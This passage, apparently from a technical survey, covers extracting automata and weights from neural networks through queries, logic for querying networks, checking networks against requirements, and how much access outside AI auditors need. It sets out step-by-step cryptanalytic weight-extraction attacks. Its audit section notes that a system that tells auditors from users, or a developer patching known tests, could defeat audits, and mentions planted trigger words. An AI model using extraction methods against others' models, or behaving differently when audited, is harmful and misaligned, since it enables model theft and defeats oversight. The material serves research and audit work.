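A DFA with zero error on the test set was not necessarily exact. For task 2, the eight-state DFA made no test-set errors, but stronger tests found counterexamples and produced a ten-state DFA. Stronger tests also substantially enlarged the 18-state DFA for task 6. Muškardin and colleagues judged the networks for tasks 9 to 11 to be non-regular and stopped learning after a fixed number of rounds. The network for task 1 may have behaved like a context-free grammar, and increasing the DFA from 200 to 7,708 states reduced the error only from about 12 to 7.5 per cent. Muškardin and colleagues found no structure in the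 network for task 8.

The victory is less informative than it looks, partly because the baseline was very weak. On task 9, its error and another team's add up to exactly 100 per cent, which suggests that one model accepted every word and the other rejected every word. The same is true on task 11. Eyraud and colleagues had also left out every network that the baseline could handle, so the competition contained only cases where simple clustering fails. Several of the networks read each word in both directions, so they had no single left-to-right hidden state to cluster.

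The scoring also complicates the comparison, because accuracy counted for half of the score, and memory use and speed for a quarter each. On tasks 2 to 7 the leading entries all had errors at or near zero, so memory use decided their ranking, and the software libraries each team had installed took up much of that memory. Another team, kawa_yo, ranked first on tasks 2 to 8, while the overall winners led on the other four. In the second track, for networks that predict the next symbol, the winners came first on nine of the ten tasks, but the baseline there was also a black-box method. When Eyraud and colleagues wrote their report, they did not know how the entrants had built their models, so the results don't show whether the black-box method beat a good white-box one.

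## Whether weights and internal workings can be inferred from answers

Whether an analyst can work out a network's weights and hidden states from its answers depends mostly on the inputs it accepts. If it accepts only words or yes-or-no values, many different networks give exactly the same answers, and no number of queries can tell them apart. If it accepts arbitrary real numbers, an analyst can work out almost all of its weights from its answers.

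### One function, many networks

Suppose a network has two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and should accept when exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden neurons are enough. The network computes the score

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and accepts if the score is at least 0.5. ReLU, as before, replaces negative numbers with zero. The score is 1 for the inputs 01 and 10, and 0 for 00 and 11. Each row of this table gives a different network with the same four answers:

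| Change | new score | same answers on |
|---|---|---|
| swap the two neurons | −2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | all real inputs |
| rescale one neuron | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.2·ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10) | all real inputs |
| add a layer | ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂)) − 2·ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)) | all real inputs |
| use a lookup table | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 00, 01, 10, 11 |
| change one weight | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 00, 01, 10, 11 |

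*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists changes to a network that no black-box attack can detect: swapping neurons, rescaling them, merging those with identical weights, and deleting those whose outputs later layers don't use. Adding a layer that copies the previous ReLU layer's outputs also has no effect, because those outputs are non-negative and ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. A network could have a hundred such layers and still give the same answers, so the answers put no upper limit on its depth.

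The lookup table has one neuron for each accepted input. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 1 on the input 10 and 0 on the other three. The same construction works for any Boolean function of n inputs, though it can take up to 2^n neurons. So whatever method a trained network uses, a lookup table could give the same answers. In the table's final row, the weight −3 could be any number below −1.5 without changing any of the four answers, so the answers don't determine that weight.

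Moore's 1956 result implies that no input-output experiment could distinguish a recurrent network from a transformer if both recognise (ab)\* perfectly. Answers on discrete inputs therefore cannot determine the weights, depth or algorithm of a network whose architecture is unknown. Knowing the architecture would rule out an extra layer, but not swapped or rescaled neurons.

### How changes of slope locate neurons

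The original network and the lookup table differ on inputs other than 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5), the original scores 1 and the lookup table scores 0. An analyst who can submit fractions can tell them apart with one query, and can learn much more about the network with further queries.

As the input to a ReLU network moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until some neuron switches on or off and the rate changes. In the example, when x₂ is fixed at 0 and x₁ increases, the score stays at 0 until x₁ = 0, rises with slope 1 until x₁ = 1, and then falls with slope −1. The two bends are the points where the two neurons switch.

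Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, built an attack on these bends, treating the weights much like the secret key of a cipher. It recovers the network layer by layer:

1. The analyst follows random lines through the input space and records where the slope changes. At each such point, one neuron's value before the ReLU is exactly zero.
2. At each point the analyst measures the slope on both sides, in every input direction. The other neurons contribute the same amount on both sides, so the change in slope is this neuron's weight for that input, times a factor common to all inputs. Dividing one change by another gives the ratio of two weights.
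3. Points that keep giving the same ratios belong to one neuron in the first layer. Points from neurons in deeper layers give different ratios.
4. The analyst works out on which side of its bend each neuron is active.
5. Once the first layer is known, the analyst can compute its output for any input and attack the second layer in a similar way.

In the example, the slope at (1, 0) drops from 1 to −1 in both input directions, so the neuron's two input weights are equal. Since the neuron switches at (1, 0), it switches along the whole line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The change of −2 is the product of an input weight and the output weight. The scale of these weights remains unknown, since 1 × (−2) and 10 × (−0.2) give the same product, but it doesn't affect the network's output.

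The researchers used this attack to extract a 100,000-parameter network that recognises handwritten digits. It took about three million queries, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^(−25) on any input.

The slowest step was finding the side of the bend on which each neuron is active. The terms −2·ReLU(z) and −2·ReLU(−z) bend at the same place and by the same amount, but confusing them gives a different function. In most wide layers the 2020 attack had to try every combination of sides, or 2^256 for 256 neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues avoided this search by changing the input slightly, in a direction that moves the target neuron much more than the others. The ReLU passes this change on to the output only if the neuron is active. Comparing the two sides at about 200 points was usually enough to identify the active one.

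In one experiment, researchers found the active sides of all 2,048 hidden neurons in an image classifier with about 1.2 million weights, in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. They took the ratios of the weights as given, so they did not extract the complete network.

The attacker's freedom to choose inputs is essential. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest that it is NP-complete to decide whether some two-layer network of three neurons fits a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed sample is hard in the same way.

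### Labels, smooth units and unknown sizes

The attacks described so far need the exact numerical output. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) presents an attack that needs only the winning class, such as "dog" or "car". Labels have no slope, but the analyst can find the decision boundary, where the label changes, by binary search between two inputs with different labels. The boundary is flat except for bends where a neuron switches on or off.

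The two flat pieces meet in an edge that lies inside the neuron's switching boundary. One edge doesn't determine that boundary, just as one line doesn't determine a plane, but a second edge from elsewhere does. To find the neuron's active side, the analyst measures how far each flat piece extends before the next bend. The distance is usually shorter on the active side, because there the neuron adds to the changes in later layers.

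They reported extracting 935,370 parameters from an image classifier. But Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, point out that the attack was not fully black-box, because its search for neurons' active sides in trained networks read the networks' internal states. Ito and colleagues replaced that search with a calculation that normally needs no further queries. They then ran the whole attack from labels alone on networks trained to classify small images. These networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, far smaller than the 2024 classifier. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98 per cent of 100,000 random inputs.

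Some neurons may also be undetectable from labels. The two-neuron example accepts when x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so its decision boundary is two parallel lines with no bends. Its neurons switch along x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, which never meet that boundary. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their attack cannot find a neuron that does not affect the boundary's shape, though they consider this unlikely in normally trained networks. However, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that one neuron that is almost always active can stop the attack, and that finding inputs where such a neuron switches gets exponentially harder with depth.

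Networks with smooth units, such as the GELU and SiLU units often used in transformers, have no bends, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues excluded smooth functions from their attack. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, exploit the fact that these functions are nearly linear outside a narrow range. They recover weights and biases, and can also identify the activation function if the analyst does not know it.

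In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) use curvature to attack the feed-forward layers inside transformers. The second derivatives of a neuron's output form a matrix proportional to wwᵀ, where w is the column vector of its weights. For w = (1, 3), the rows of wwᵀ are (1, 3) and (3, 9). Each measurement gives a different weighted sum of the neurons' matrices, and Hasan and Vassilev look for the set of weight vectors that fits all the measurements. Since w and −w give the same matrix, the sign of w stays unknown.

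On image classifiers, Hasan and Vassilev used 8,193 queries to recover the directions of the weight vectors with an average cosine similarity above 0.91. They then fitted the layer's remaining weights, and the classifier with the copied layer chose the same label as the original for more than 92 per cent of images. Rounding the outputs weakened the attack, but adjusting the spacing between queries restored it. The main limitation is that the analyst has to feed vectors directly into one inner layer and read the output.

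Most of these attacks assume that the analyst knows the number and width of the layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recover both. They guess a layer's width, starting from 1, and run part of the attack on the next layer. If the true width is 16, the recovered weight vectors end in exactly four zeros when the guess is 20, and have no such zeros when the guess is 16 or less.

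*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of an image. The zeros in the recovered vectors show the size and spacing of the patches. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Wei, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends extraction to recurrent networks with ReLU units, the closest case to a network that processes words. It uses controlled inputs that make the recurrent network equivalent to a feed-forward one.

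| Attack | assumed architecture | inputs | answers | recovered | still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | fully connected ReLU, sizes known | any real vector | exact scores | active sides, given the weight ratios | neuron order, scale |
| Carlini and colleagues | fully connected ReLU, sizes known | any real vector | label | weights and biases | neuron order, scale, exact scores |
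| Ito and colleagues | fully connected ReLU, sizes known | any real vector | label | weights and biases, except for neurons that are almost never active | neuron order, scale, exact scores |
| Asselineau and colleagues | smooth units, activation function may be unknown | any real vector | exact scores | weights and biases | neuron order |
| Hasan and Vassilev | one transformer layer, fully known | real vectors fed into the layer | the layer's exact output | directions of the first set of weights | neuron order, sign, length |
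| Shen and colleagues | fully connected ReLU, sizes unknown | any real vector | exact scores | depth, widths and weights | neuron order, scale |
| Liu and colleagues | convolutional ReLU, sizes unknown | any real vector | exact scores or label | layer structure, and weights with an existing attack | neuron order, scale |
| Wei and colleagues | recurrent ReLU | controlled sequences | exact scores or label | recurrent weights | neuron order, scale |

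All of these attacks rely on tiny changes to an input, which an analyst can't make when the network is a Boolean acceptor of words, because the smallest change to a word is a whole symbol. The network turns each symbol into a fixed vector, so with a two-letter alphabet, words of ten letters give the analyst only 1,024 points to query, and none of them is guaranteed to lie near a bend.

A one-bit answer also defeats the attacks of Canales-Martínez et al., Asselineau et al., Hasan et al. and Shen et al., which need numerical outputs. It would not by itself defeat those of Carlini et al., Ito et al., Liu et al. and Wei et al. Hiding the architecture violates another assumption of most of the attacks. Even those of Shen et al. and Liu et al., which do not require knowing the network's sizes, require knowing that it is fully connected or convolutional.

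Numerical outputs can reveal some weights even when the inputs are words. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) cites an attack that recovered a language model's final weight matrix from the probabilities its public interface returned. The model multiplies this matrix by a much shorter vector to score every token, so enough lists of scores reveal the space the matrix spans. The attack recovers the matrix only up to a change of basis, and a wrapper that returns a single bit would hide the scores the attack needs.

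### Questions about the function and questions about the network

Some questions about a network depend only on its inputs and outputs, while others depend on its internal parts. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2025) make this distinction precise in *Query Languages for Neural Networks*, using two logical languages for ReLU networks with real-valued inputs.

The black-box language is first-order logic over the real numbers, with a symbol F for the network's function. Its formulas can use arithmetic, comparisons, "for every" and "there exists". For example, this formula states that inputs close to a give outputs close to F(a), where d measures distance:

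∀x (d(x, a) < ε ⇒ |F(x) − F(a)| < δ)

The white-box language describes the network as a graph of neurons with weights on the connections. Its variables stand for neurons instead of real numbers, and it can add up weights. A query can check whether the first layer has more than a million neurons, or find which neurons could be removed without much effect on a given output. It can also distinguish the two-neuron network above from the version with an extra layer, by checking whether any hidden neuron feeds another. No black-box formula can distinguish them, because both networks compute the same function F.

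The white-box language can also express some questions about F that the black-box language cannot, such as whether the integral of F from 0 to 1 is zero. If the network has one input and one hidden layer, a neuron with weight w and bias b bends the function at −b/w. A white-box formula can compute the function's height at each bend and add up the areas between the bends. To show that no black-box formula can do this, Grohe and colleagues take two finite sets of points and build a function with an upward tooth at each point of one set and a downward tooth of the same size at each point of the other. The integral is zero exactly when the two sets have the same number of points, and first-order logic cannot express whether they do.

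Conversely, the black-box language can express whether F(0) = 0, but the white-box language cannot if the number of layers is unlimited. A white-box formula has a fixed length and no loops, so it can handle only a fixed number of layers. Grohe and colleagues prove that if such a formula gives the same result for any two networks that compute the same function, whatever their depth, then it gives the same result for every network. This limit comes from the language, not from white-box access, since an ordinary program with a loop can evaluate a network of any depth.

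The white-box language can express a black-box formula if the number of inputs and layers is fixed and the formula is linear, meaning that it multiplies variables only by constants. The proof divides the space of inputs into finitely many cells and uses small groups of neurons to represent them. The formula about inputs close to a is linear for common distance measures, so it has a white-box equivalent for each fixed depth.

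"Black-box" here restricts what a formula can mention, but not how someone checks whether it is true. "For every x" covers infinitely many inputs, and no finite number of queries can check them all. The evaluation method that Grohe and colleagues describe first turns the network into a formula, which requires the network's weights.

### Whether a model of behaviour explains a network

People often present an extracted automaton as an explanation of the network. The existence of different networks with identical answers suggests an argument against this:

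1. An explanation of a network's decisions must describe the process inside the network that produces them.
2. Networks with different internal processes can give the same answer to every input.
3. An exact model built from answers alone, such as the minimal DFA, is the same for all of these networks.
4. The model therefore cannot show which process a particular network uses.
5. So the model does not explain that network's decisions.

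The second and third premises are mathematical facts, and the fourth step follows from them. We can still infer from the answers which words a recurrent network has to distinguish in its hidden states, though not how it does so.

The dispute is about whether an explanation has to describe the internal process. A defender of behavioural models can reply that an exact model is enough to answer every question about what the network will do, such as whether it accepts a given word, whether it accepts any word containing bb, and what smallest change would turn a rejected word into an accepted one. Grohe and colleagues give credit decisions as an example. A person whose application fails wants to know what to change, and reading the weights would add nothing to the answer, because it is the same for every network that computes the same function.

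This reply is convincing for someone who uses the network as it is, but not for someone who plans to alter it. If an engineer deletes the second hidden neuron from the two-neuron network, only ReLU(x₁ + x₂) remains, and the network also accepts 11. Deleting the second neuron from the lookup table leaves ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which still rejects 11 but now also rejects 01. A model of the original four answers predicts neither result. Further training could also affect the two networks differently.

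An internal description is not automatically an explanation either. A complete list of a million weights determines every answer, but nobody can read the network's rule from it. A simpler account of the hidden states may reflect how the observer grouped them, as Kolen objected. Behavioural models can also be too large to understand, as the DFA with 3,945 states showed.

The defender's reply also depends on the extracted model being exact. Extracted models are usually approximate, and where a DFA disagrees with its network, it misdescribes the behaviour it is supposed to capture. Knowing how the network works internally can then help even an analyst who cares only about behaviour. For instance, an analyst who knows that a network counts open brackets in a 32-bit integer can predict the nesting depth at which it will fail, which no feasible set of queries would reveal.

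## Checking a network against a requirement through queries

An analyst often extracts a model to answer a single question, such as whether the network ever accepts a word containing bb. This is easy to check on a DFA, because a standard algorithm finds a word that the DFA accepts and the requirement forbids, if one exists. But the result is about the DFA, and the network may classify that word differently.

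### Checking each hypothesis as it appears

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) dealt with this problem in *Black Box Checking*. They had in mind a user who must run acceptance tests on a system without seeing its design. The user knows the alphabet, can restart the system, and knows an upper limit n on its number of states. The requirement takes the form of an automaton that accepts the forbidden words. The procedure then repeats these steps:

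1. L\* proposes a hypothesis.
2. A model checker, a program that compares a model with a requirement, looks for a forbidden word that the hypothesis accepts.
3. If it finds one, the user runs that word on the real system. If the system accepts the word, it violates the requirement. If not, the hypothesis is wrong, and L\* receives the word as a counterexample.
4. If it finds none, the user tests the hypothesis against the system with the W-method, for up to n states. Any counterexample goes to L\*. If there is none, the system satisfies the requirement.

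Suppose a network has learned (ab)\* perfectly and the requirement forbids words containing bb. The first hypothesis from L\* has two states, and the words a and b lead to the same one. The model checker runs this hypothesis in parallel with a three-state DFA for the forbidden words and finds that both accept bb. The network rejects bb, so this is a false alarm. L\* then uses bb as a counterexample to build the correct three-state DFA. Finding this counterexample took no random testing.

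If the system violates the requirement, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with l, the number of states the system needs. If it doesn't, the W-method has to rule out every larger machine with up to n states, the assumed limit, which adds a term on the order of l³p^(n−l+1) for an alphabet of p symbols. With l = 3, n = 20 and p = 2, that term is about seven million steps. Peled and colleagues used combination locks to prove that every method takes exponential time in the worst case, though for almost all randomly generated machines their procedure finds an existing error in polynomial time. A user who knows no limit n can still run the procedure. Any violation it finds is real, but if it finds none, the user can conclude only that the system is either correct or larger than some size that depends on the time spent.

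Most later users skipped the intermediate checks and ran the model checker only on the final model. *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of skipping these checks on 77 benchmark models of Bluetooth devices, secure-connection protocols and industrial controllers, none of which is a neural network. The models contained 310 known violations. Checking every hypothesis found 304 of them in at least one of 50 runs, and 278 in an average run. For 118 violations, the researchers could also learn the full model. In those cases, checking every hypothesis took on average 3 per cent of the queries that full learning needed, and never more than 53 per cent.

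Small, wrong hypotheses were often enough to expose violations. The hypotheses that did so had 17 states on average, compared with 210 for the full models. For one controller with 3,966 states, hypotheses of about 14 states exposed five violations. Generating tests from the requirements alone, without a learned model, found only 32 of 48 selected violations, even with ten times as many tests. Pellen and colleagues also checked every answer against the requirements as it arrived, including answers to the queries that their learning algorithm, L#, used to build its hypotheses. This saved about a fifth of the queries per violation.

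When the search had to run to the end because some requirement held, checking along the way still took 92 per cent of the queries needed for full learning. That figure leaves out the hardest part, which is recognising when a hypothesis is correct. The researchers could stop at that point because they had the true models, but an analyst of a real black box does not. The early detection is encouraging for neural networks, whose full models are often too large to learn. But a trained network's errors may be less orderly than a protocol's, so the percentages may not apply to networks.

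### Learning only the violations

Mayr and colleagues do without a model of the network. They build a new Boolean acceptor V that accepts only the violations:

V(w) = 1 if T(w) = 1 and the requirement forbids w; otherwise V(w) = 0.

A program answers a membership query by running the network on w, checking w against the requirement and combining the two yes-or-no results. Bounded-L\* then learns a DFA for V, using the PAC test in place of equivalence queries. The method first appeared in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020).

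If the network has no violations, V rejects every word and its minimal DFA has one state, however complicated the network is. In the example with bb, L\* queries the empty word, a and b, gets three rejections and proposes the DFA that rejects everything. Only the random test of that DFA remains, and the analyst never has to learn (ab)\*.

The requirement can be anything a program can evaluate one word at a time, such as a grammar, a short script or a second network. Checking an extracted DFA instead limits the choice of requirement. No algorithm can decide in general whether every word a DFA accepts satisfies a context-free requirement, although algorithms exist for simple cases such as Dyck-1.

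### Why only a violation is certain

If the learned DFA accepts at least one word, the network breaks the requirement, and the observation table contains a word that shows it. Each accepting state of the DFA has a representative word u in the table. L\* makes the state accepting only if the table holds a 1 for u, which means that V accepted u. V accepts only words that the network accepts and the requirement forbids, so u is a violation.

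The proof depends on that 1 coming from running the network itself. If the analyst had inferred the entry from rules about which words are interchangeable, as Fica and Otop do to save queries, or had queried a second network trained to imitate the first, the 1 would not be proof of anything about the original network.

A run can also hit its size limit with a DFA that rejects every word but fails the PAC test. V must accept the sampled word on which the DFA failed, so that word also proves a violation.

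If the DFA rejects everything and passes, we can conclude only that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of words from the sampling distribution violate the requirement. A network that violates it on a single word would almost always pass.

Also, only the words in the table are known for certain to be violations or not. The DFA generalises from them to other words, often infinitely many, and some of the words it accepts may not be violations. An analyst who only wants to know whether the network violates the requirement can stop at the first 1 in the table. Mayr and colleagues let the run continue because the finished DFA shows what the violations have in common.

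### Results on recurrent networks

They tried the method on LSTM networks, with five runs for each choice of ε and δ:

| Network | result on ordinary data | requirement for accepted words | violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100% of 50,000 validation words correct | balanced | no |
| Dyck-2 | 99.646% of 50,000 validation words correct | balanced | yes |
| cruise controller | 99.91% of 16,000 test words correct | each braking needs a new acceleration first | no |
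| shopping site | 100% of 16,000 test words correct | no purchase with an empty cart | yes |
| shopping site | the same | no two purchases in a row | yes |
| Hadoop logs | no abnormal log accepted in a test set of 33,600 | no message type missing from normal logs | yes |
| Hadoop logs | the same | message types 4 and 21 at most five times in total | no |
| DNA | 100% of 16,455 training sequences correct | contains a TATA-box | no |

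At the strictest setting, ε = δ = 0.00005, checking the Dyck-1 network took 1.4 seconds on average and tested about 240,000 words. Extracting a DFA from the same network took 12 seconds. As a control, the researchers also checked two requirements that balanced words break, and every run found violations.

The network trained on Dyck-2, a language with two kinds of brackets, had misclassified 177 of the validation words. At least one run at each setting found a violation within the 300-second limit, but with ε = 0.005 this took about 90 seconds, and some runs ended without finding one. A confirmed violation shows that the network fails the requirement, and the runs that found none don't contradict this. An empty result at ε = 0.005 allows violations on up to 0.5 per cent of words, and the network's error rate on the validation words was 0.35 per cent.

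The cruise controller shows how a check on an extracted DFA can mislead. The researchers tried 15 times to extract a DFA from the network, and eight attempts timed out. Five of the seven resulting DFAs broke the braking requirement, but the network rejected every offending word that the model checker returned. The researchers then drew 2 million random words for each of the five DFAs, and the network accepted none of those that the DFA accepted in violation of the requirement. The violations probably came from errors in the DFAs, although random words cannot prove the network correct. The direct check of V found no violation in any run and took less than a second.

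This comparison somewhat favours the new method. Black-box checking would have returned each false alarm to L\* as a counterexample, but Mayr and colleagues compared their method only with extraction followed by a check. Their experiments therefore don't show which of the two query-based methods is better.

For the shopping site, they planted faulty sessions in the training data and trained the network until it accepted them. The check found both faults. One violation was a session in which a user opens the site, lists the products and buys with an empty cart. The learned DFA showed that the fault appeared whenever a user listed products in an open session, so a developer would know where to look.

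For the empty-cart requirement with ε = δ = 0.01, learning the violations took 175 seconds, while extracting the network's own DFA took 36, though the first violation appeared after about four seconds. The set of violations is trivial to learn if it is empty, but otherwise it can be more complicated than the network's language.

The Hadoop classifier, which reads logs from a distributed file system, consists of a language model and a wrapper that accepts a log as normal if the model gives the whole log a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁷. It had accepted no abnormal logs in testing, but every run found accepted logs with message types that appeared in no normal training log. In the learned DFA, such messages could appear as the first or second message of a log.

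The wrapper may be partly responsible, since the probability of a short log is a product of few factors. A log of two messages with probabilities 0.01 and 0.0001 has probability 10⁻⁶, which passes.

The DNA classifier gives the clearest evidence for learning only the violations. It decides whether a sequence of 50 letters contains a TATA-box, a six-letter region rich in T and A that marks where copying of a gene begins. Every attempt to extract a DFA timed out, but the check of V finished in every run. At the strictest setting, it tested about 106,000 random sequences in 14 minutes, more than six times the number in the training set.

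By the researchers' definition, about two-thirds of random sequences lack the box, so most of the sample could have exposed a violation. But the check covers only one kind of error, and a network that rejected every sequence would pass it. To find TATA-boxes that the network misses, an analyst would need a second check for sequences that have the box but that the network rejects.

The method can also compare two networks. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on the fifth Tomita language, words with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and another on only part of that language. Both passed the check that they accept no words outside the language, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.0001. They then replaced V with an acceptor for the words on which the two networks disagree. The learned DFA's language was not empty, and they traced the difference to the empty word, which only the first network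 accepts. L\* always queries the empty word first, so a single query proved that the networks differ.

### Audits by outsiders who can only submit queries

Methods like these suit an auditor who may not have access to a system's weights or code. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have to rely on black-box interaction, while a company's own teams may have full access, and growing secrecy among competing companies makes black-box techniques more desirable.

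Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should get at least query access. The same training data, training procedure or untrained architecture can lead to many different models, so none of these shows how the released system behaves, whereas its answers to queries do. Query access also reveals less about trade secrets, and the same audit still works after the developer changes the architecture.

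One proposal treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption serves as a legal presumption. The PAC test fits this scheme well. Its starting assumption is that the network violates the requirement on more than a fraction ε of words, and δ bounds the probability of clearing such a network by mistake.

Many legal requirements, though, are not rules that a single input can break. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits that compare an automated hiring tool's selection rates between groups of applicants. There is no set of violating words to learn, so an auditor has to estimate the rates from samples.

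Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that finitely many queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions, so black-box tests can show that failures exist but not that they are absent. The theorem on violations has the same asymmetry, since a finding of no violations holds only under an assumed distribution.

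They add that the auditor's choice of inputs biases the result, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. This is a good reply to Cen and Alur, who consider the results of black-box audits guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the system cannot distinguish an auditor from an ordinary user.

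An auditor with white-box access can search for failures using gradients, which show how small changes to the input or internal activations affect the output. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether suppressed abilities return. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. Finding no tailoring in sample conversations is some evidence that the chatbot doesn't do this, but it would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal activations whether the user was conservative or liberal.

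White-box access clearly makes failures easier to find, but it is less certain that it helps prove there are none. Casper and colleagues describe thorough analysis of large networks as an open challenge and acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. The undecidability results for recurrent networks hold even when the analyst has the weights.

Developers object to deeper access mainly because secrets might leak. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could analyse a model through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, under confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors.

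In 2025 the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, and the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations called for "sufficient" technical access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that neither specifies when an evaluator needs which kind of access. They propose three levels. Query access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability might call for partial access to internals, and a model whose release depends on the evaluation might call for full access. The time evaluators get also matters. In 2025, two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

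Current practice still falls short of these proposals. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide what access outsiders get, and often allow only queries. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits, found that only a quarter discuss the vendor's involvement, although auditors of medical devices and corporate IT systems get full access.

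*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) considers data and computing power as well as access, because they also allow more extensive tests and more confident findings. More queries tighten the bound from a PAC test, but no realistic number of queries will find a planted 40-letter trigger word. An auditor's best hope of finding one is to examine the weights or the training data.
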